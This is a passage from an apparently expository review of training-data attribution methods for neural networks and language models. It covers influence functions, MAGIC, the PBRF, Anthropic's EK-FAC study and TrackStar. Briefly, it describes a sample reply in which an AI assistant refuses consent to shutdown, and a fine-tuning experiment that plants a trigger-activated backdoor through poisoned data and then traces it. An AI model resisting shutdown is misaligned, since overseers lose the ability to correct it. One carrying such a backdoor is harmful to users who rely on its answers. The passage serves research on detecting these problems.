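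They propose two ways of choosing the mixes. MAGE is designed to reconstruct the whole table of scores as accurately as possible, so queries with large scores have the most influence on which mixes are chosen. SPELL weights all queries equally and is designed to produce a high LDS. With 50 backward passes for 500 CIFAR-10 queries and 1% of the data removed, SPELL scored 0.34, compared with 0.25 for random mixes and 0.91 for the full computation. Doubling the number of passes raised SPELL's score to 0.45. On the children's stories, 50 passes gave 0.39, compared with 0.995 for the full computation.

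Choosing better mixes probably won't close most of this gap. Chen and colleagues also computed the full table of scores and used it to find nearly ideal mixes, which would be pointless in practice but shows roughly what 50 passes could achieve. These mixes scored only 0.39 on CIFAR-10. The 500 queries depend on the training data in too many different ways for 50 measurements to describe them well.

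### Long training runs

Other researchers had already tried to follow the path of training, not just examine the final model. An influence estimate based only on the final model ignores when the network saw each example. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that such an estimate therefore can't distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Juhan Bae and colleagues proposed SOURCE, a method that accounts for the path with less computation. It divides training into a few segments and, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, assumes that curvature and gradients follow a stationary pattern within each one. SOURCE can reflect the learning-rate schedule and an example's position in training without differentiating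 every step.

Approximating the path introduces its own errors. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues studied methods that assume plain gradient descent even for models trained with AdamW, a now-standard variant of Adam. They predicted the effect of leaving an example out of a single update, then retrained to check. For GPT-2, at one typical learning rate, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.43 to 0.83. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, it rose from 0.12 to 0.51. MAGIC avoids this error because it differentiates the actual optimiser.

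Correcting the optimiser didn't remove all of the error. For a small fully connected network on MNIST, the corrected method reached a correlation of 0.79 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.21 at a rate a hundred times higher. Predictions were also worse for examples that the network saw early, with many steps still to come. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the first-order approximation, whose errors grow with the size of each step and accumulate over later ones. MAGIC relies on the same approximation. (The formula they build on also replaces each step's Hessian with a cheaper matrix, so some of the remaining error may come from there.)

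Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on much longer runs. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic problems, and measured how blocks of 512 training tokens affected the loss on held-out problems. For the smaller model, which trained for 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores overflowed. The backward gradient had grown by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, growth over the whole run would multiply it by about $10^{53}$, and single-precision numbers only go up to about $10^{38}$.

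Clipping the gradient during the backward pass kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With 12 retrained subsets per seed, neither is distinguishable from zero. Clipped scores are no longer the exact influence function, so these results don't strictly show that the exact one fails. But even if a computer could store a slope of $10^{50}$, it would be no use for predicting a modest change in loss. Lee and colleagues also tried a stronger form of damping inside the optimiser to make training smoother, but the model then failed to learn arithmetic at all. Ilyas and Engstrom hadn't met this problem because their language-model tests all used fine-tuning.

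Shorter stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues resumed the larger model from four saved checkpoints, trained it for another 100 steps each time, and attributed only those steps. With 1% of the blocks removed, the median LDS was 0.99 at three checkpoints and 0.86 at the fourth. As a comparison, they scored blocks simply by how well their gradients matched the query's at the starting checkpoint, which gave correlations near zero in most of the windows they tried. For the smaller model, longer windows quickly became unreliable:

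| Steps attributed (256 blocks per step) | LDS |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.28 |
| 400 | −0.08 |

Larger batches also helped, but batch size and step count varied together in many of the tests, so the limit isn't a fixed number of steps. The score of 0.86 came from the checkpoint where the model was just starting to solve the held-out problems, which is probably the moment a researcher would most like to explain. SOURCE might have been a useful alternative for the full run, but it exceeded the researchers' 24-hour computing limit.

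### One run or the average over many

Lee and colleagues found that scores from one run barely predict scores from another. When they changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks had correlations between $-0.01$ and 0.09. Ilyas and Engstrom's suggestion of averaging over seeds remains correct in principle, but such low agreement means it would take a great deal of compute. If scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.05, roughly 80 runs would have to be averaged for the result to have a correlation of 0.9 with the true average. For a single query, each of those runs would take several times as much compute as training the model.

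Patterns across whole types of data were more stable. In run after run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were heavily overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. That shows only that the loss is sensitive to them, so Lee and colleagues also deleted each type and retrained for eight passes over the remaining data. Without worked examples the model solved none of the 200 held-out problems, compared with an average of 148 after random deletion. Without arithmetic facts it solved 126. (The held-out problems had the same format as the worked examples, which must account for some of the difference.)

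Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should predict how the training data changes the whole distribution of outcomes over random seeds. This can reveal effects that an average doesn't show. In one small regression task, removing the training point with the largest effect on the distribution moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A different point had the largest effect on the average.

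They also arrive at the classical influence formula without assuming convexity. Let $r_t$ be the parameters' response, by step $t$, to a small reduction in one example's weight. Averaged over random batches and leaving out constants, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ updates it by

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\,r_t + \eta \nabla \ell_j.$$

If the response stops changing, so that $r_{t+1} = r_t$, then $H r = \nabla \ell_j$ and $r = H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j$, the formula for a convex loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for stochastic gradient descent that ends in any local minimum, even one with flat directions. The response converges to the influence function at that minimum, plus a possible component along the flat directions, which had little effect on predictions in their test. On a small regression network, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late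 in training.

The proof requires a suitably decaying learning rate, fast enough convergence, and an example whose gradient doesn't point along the flat directions. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, they expect the response to diverge. Under the proof's conditions, the classical formula can give the right slope for a run that has converged, so non-convexity is a less serious objection than it first appeared. The result doesn't cover networks whose training stops before convergence, and it doesn't guarantee that retraining after actually deleting an example would reach the same minimum.

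In a later version of the paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues object to fixing the seed. They argue that training can be chaotic, so a small change to the data may send even a fixed-seed run to a distant minimum. They add that deleting an example can shift all later examples into different batches. Chen and colleagues avoid this shift in their tests by setting the removed examples' weights to zero and keeping the batches as they were. Chaotic training is a real concern, and the failures on long runs are consistent with it.

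Their data-pruning experiment supports averaging, at least for approximate methods. They used influence-function approximations to choose 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose removal should improve an image classifier. Accuracy improved more when they chose the images by their average estimated effect over ten networks than when they chose a separate set for each network from its own estimates, even though they retrained each network with its original seed. Exact single-run scores might do better than these approximations, but removing 10% of the data is a larger change than the ones MAGIC predicts best.

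The distributional view also weakens some of the older evidence against influence functions, including the low leave-one-out correlations that Basu and colleagues reported, because noise between training runs can hide the small effect of removing one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found almost no correlation between leave-one-out predictions and retraining results for individual runs, but a clear correlation after averaging both over many seeds.

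## Anthropic's 2023 study and other evidence from language models

Noise between training runs is one explanation for why influence estimates match retraining poorly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) proposed another in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, arguing that the usual formula is fairly accurate but estimates something other than the effect of retraining. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic relied on this interpretation when they applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

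### From retraining to the PBRF

Bae and colleagues turned leave-one-out retraining into the usual influence estimate one change at a time, and measured how much each change shifted the network's outputs.

1. **Warm-start gap:** retrain from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones. The result may be a different minimum.
2. **Proximity gap:** add the penalty for moving away from the trained parameters that damping implies.
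3. **Non-convergence gap:** replace the training loss with a measure of how far the network's outputs have moved from their current values. Most training stops early, so more training on the original loss would change the network even if nobody removed an example.
4. **Linearization error:** replace the network and its losses with simple approximations around the current parameters.
5. **Solver error:** solve the resulting equations only approximately.

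The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) includes the new starting point, the penalty and the new loss, but neither of the approximations. If $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters where training stopped, the PBRF for removing example $j$ is

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell_j(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

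The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the network's output on example $i$ has moved. For common losses, minimising it amounts to training the network on its own current predictions instead of the true labels. The middle term pushes up the network's loss on example $j$, and the last term is the damping penalty.

In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, two training steps brought $\theta$ to 2.56. Without damping, the PBRF for removing the 10 minimises $2(\theta - 2.56)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 10)^2$, which gives $\theta = 0.08$, a change of $-2.48$. The influence formula gave $-1.86$, and retraining gave $-1.54$. In a much larger dataset with the same mean and the same amount of training, the formula and the PBRF would nearly agree, but both would overestimate the change from retraining.

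Bae and colleagues tested this on several kinds of network by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch, and the two approximation errors were usually at least ten times smaller. In a small language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

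| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions per network, the differences among the lower correlations mean little. The high correlations in the last column show that the linear approximation and the solver work well, but not that the PBRF is worth knowing, because the damped Gauss–Newton formula is by construction the derivative of the PBRF. The linearization error rose sharply, however, when Bae and colleagues removed more of the data.

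Researchers still use this interpretation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the classical formula's unrealistic assumptions.

### Making the calculation feasible with EK-FAC

Roger Grosse and Juhan Bae, who had both worked on the PBRF paper, were among the leaders of Anthropic's 2023 study, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Grosse, Bae and colleagues examined four models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For a given prompt and completion, they looked for the training sequences that would most raise the completion's probability if an extra copy were added to the training data.

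They approximated the Gauss–Newton matrix with EK-FAC, which treats layers as independent and relies on the structure of each layer's gradient. For one token, that gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If the two vary independently, the layer's curvature $G$ factors into two much smaller matrices:

$$G \approx A \otimes S.$$

Here $A$ contains the average products of pairs of inputs, $S$ contains the average products of pairs of output gradients, and $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Inverting $G$ only requires inverting $A$ and $S$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full curvature matrix has 16 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have 17 million in total.

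The independence assumption is crude, and EK-FAC partly corrects for it by keeping the directions given by $A$ and $S$ but measuring the actual curvature along each one. Damping then adds a constant to each measurement. Grosse and colleagues computed this approximation once per model and reused it for every query, whereas Koh and Liang's iterative method starts again each time. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

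Anthropic's researchers still needed a gradient for every training sequence they wanted to score. Doing this for the whole corpus would take as much computation as training the model, so they narrowed the search in two ways. The first was to keep only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This took little computation, but it missed influential sequences worded differently from the query. The second was to compress the query vectors enough to hold hundreds of them in memory, then score random training sequences against all of them at once. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens this way, or about 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the corpus.

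Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF. They computed the PBRF accurately for small networks and approximated it with many further training steps for the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the iterative method did and took far less time. Both did better than a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature.

### Abstraction, spread and word order

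In the larger models, the influential sequences shared less wording and more meaning with the query. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it wants to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its subject. For the largest, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal asks its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. For a word problem about selling hair clips, the smallest model's example was a legal text about elevator clips, while the largest model's top sequences worked through other math problems.

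Influence across languages also grew with model size. Grosse and colleagues took the most influential English sequences for two queries and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the same queries. This influence was negligible in the smallest model.

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of training sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But no single sequence had a large effect. In the largest model, few influence scores exceeded 0.1, the level at which another copy of the sequence would raise the completion's probability by about 10%. Grosse and colleagues concluded that typical responses don't come from memorising a few passages. As a check, they tried six queries that quote famous texts, and the top sequences always contained the quotation.

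The claim that individual effects are small depends on the absolute size of the scores. This is a weak point because Ilyas and Engstrom later found EK-FAC's predictions off by orders of magnitude in their own tests. The finding that influence is concentrated in the top 1% doesn't depend on the scores' scale.

Influence depended surprisingly strongly on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored made-up training sentences for their influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Reworded sentences had a strong influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, one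 bilingual text had an influence score of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" suggests that a model's lower layers represent words it has already read and its upper layers represent words it is about to predict, so learning in one set of layers doesn't carry over to the other. The paper also notes that full training might overcome this in ways that a local estimate can't detect.

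### No retraining of the large models

Grosse and colleagues never retrained their large models without the sequences they identified. They considered retraining prohibitively expensive and, following Bae and colleagues, a poor match for what influence functions estimate. They also left open how well the PBRF captures the parts of training that people want to understand. They compared their estimates with the PBRF only on models of up to 810 million parameters, so they did not check estimates for the 52-billion-parameter model, which produced the most striking examples, against either retraining or the PBRF.

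When choosing examples to publish, Grosse and colleagues also usually skipped high-scoring sequences that owed nearly all their influence to a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They say they don't know whether such sequences reflect errors in the method or real influence. Skipping them makes the published examples weaker evidence that the method is accurate.

The word-order finding would be easier to test than the deletions, because it concerns the effect of adding a sentence. One could train a model further on sentences in each order and compare how well the model completes the fact.

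### Which standard to use

Ilyas and his coauthors ask what a model trained on different data would do. A developer needs to know this before removing a publisher's documents or a suspected source of bad behaviour, and can test the answer by retraining. The PBRF looks much less useful here because it describes what would happen if a network were trained to reproduce its own outputs while doing slightly worse on one example, which few people want to know.

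The reply is that the PBRF concerns the model one actually has, whereas retraining from scratch gives another model, which may differ for reasons unrelated to the deleted text. Bae and colleagues add that retraining from the trained parameters mixes the effect of the deletion with that of extra training. (A fresh run of the same length as the original avoids that problem.) They also argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need an exact forecast of retraining. A local response may be enough for studying generalisation. If a passage about thirst and survival makes a refusal to shut down more likely, that is evidence about what the model has learned to treat as related, whether or not deleting the passage would change anything.

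This defence works better for claims about what the model now treats as similar than for claims about how its behaviour arose. A text might have helped an ability form early in training but have no effect on the finished model. The PBRF would miss that text's contribution, and Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits for this reason. Single-model attribution also concerns the existing model and does cover its training history, but MAGIC has so far failed on long pretraining runs.

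Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that any influence claim has to specify the behaviour it measures, the change to the data, and the process that produces the altered model. Two methods that differ on any of these may disagree even if both are exact. Their disagreement is an approximation error only when all three match.

They showed this with a regularised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The model has a single best solution, so they could compute the effects very accurately. Rankings of training examples still changed with the specification. The ranking for one extra gradient step had almost no correlation with the ranking for re-optimising the model after a tiny change in weight. Removing an example and increasing its weight also gave different rankings. With the specification fixed, the approximations became less accurate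 as the change grew. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed similar patterns.

By this account, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps arise because the usual formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining, and only the linearization and solver errors are errors in that estimate. This answers some criticisms of the formula, but it doesn't make the formula any better at predicting the results of retraining.

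The
 choice of which model output to measure can matter as much as the choice of attribution method. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions that included poisoned examples, which taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in a certain context. They then searched for the poisoned examples with TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over saved checkpoints. TracIn's detection score was 0.48 out of 1 when they measured the model's loss on the whole response, and 0.87 when they measured only its raw score for the target answer. Removing the top tenth of examples in the second ranking and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to about 5%. Retraining can therefore confirm attributions for a model of this size, at least after fine-tuning.

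### Facts in an 8-billion-parameter model

Pretraining is harder to test because each run costs so much. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and developed TrackStar, a method that can search all of it. TrackStar corrects each gradient for the optimiser's scaling, shrinks it to about 65,000 numbers, adjusts it for curvature and sets its length to 1. It stores the shrunken gradients, so a new query doesn't require another pass through the corpus.

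For their main comparison, they took 5,415 facts and searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each one. They measured how often the top ten results included a sentence stating the fact. Since repeated retraining was out of the question, they used a cheaper test of influence: train the finished model for one more step on a retrieved sentence, and see how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Chang and colleagues report these results:

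| Method | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| Gecko (text similarity) | 79.4% | 0.31 |
| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02 |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 |

Keyword search was much better at finding sentences that state the fact, but TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability 2.2 times as much. Park and colleagues had found a similar split when they deleted texts and retrained. Some of TrackStar's influential examples in the web text didn't state the fact but reinforced a common name or the usual kind of answer. In larger models and with more training, influential examples were more likely to state the fact. Keyword search may also have had an advantage in the first column because the supporting sentences in such benchmarks often share wording with the question, as *DATE-LM*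 explains.

TRAK failed even though it had done well in retraining tests on smaller models. Chang and colleagues reproduced its earlier good results in a version of the task with only 300 distractor sentences per fact. They blame the failure mostly on the output function TRAK differentiates and on the fact that it doesn't normalise gradient lengths, which lets a few sentences with large gradients dominate the results.

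The extra-step test suits TrackStar because gradient methods estimate the effect of small changes to a finished model, such as one more training step. The test measures a local response and doesn't show what would have happened if the model had been trained without the sentence.

### Models trained with and without a known property

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did retrain from scratch, on a smaller scale. They removed every training sentence they could find that contained a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They trained one GPT-2-type model on all the data and another on the filtered data, with up to 5.6 billion tokens. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the property.

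To isolate the grammatical property being tested, the researchers ranked sentences by their influence on a correct test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one. For "there" sentences with quantifiers, such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the construction. The best figures were 51% for words such as "anymore" that need a negative context and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". Keyword search scored 100% on reflexives. For facts, the best influence method reached 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

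K-FAC, which closely resembles EK-FAC but lacks its corrected curvature measurements, did best on all four grammatical constructions. TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity without any curvature information consistently did worst. Sindlinger and colleagues left out MAGIC because it scales poorly to many queries.

A sentence without the property can still help a model learn. Many of the other grammatical results were related constructions, and a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. The retraining shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but it doesn't rule out that the others mattered too.

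The effect on factual accuracy was also small. Filtering the general corpus lowered accuracy on 601 facts from 18.8% to 15.1%, a net loss of about 22 facts. The filtered model got 52 facts wrong that the full model got right, so it must have gained about 30 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. But they trained with only one seed, and the data order differed between the two models, so some of the 52 losses may not have been caused by the missing sentences.
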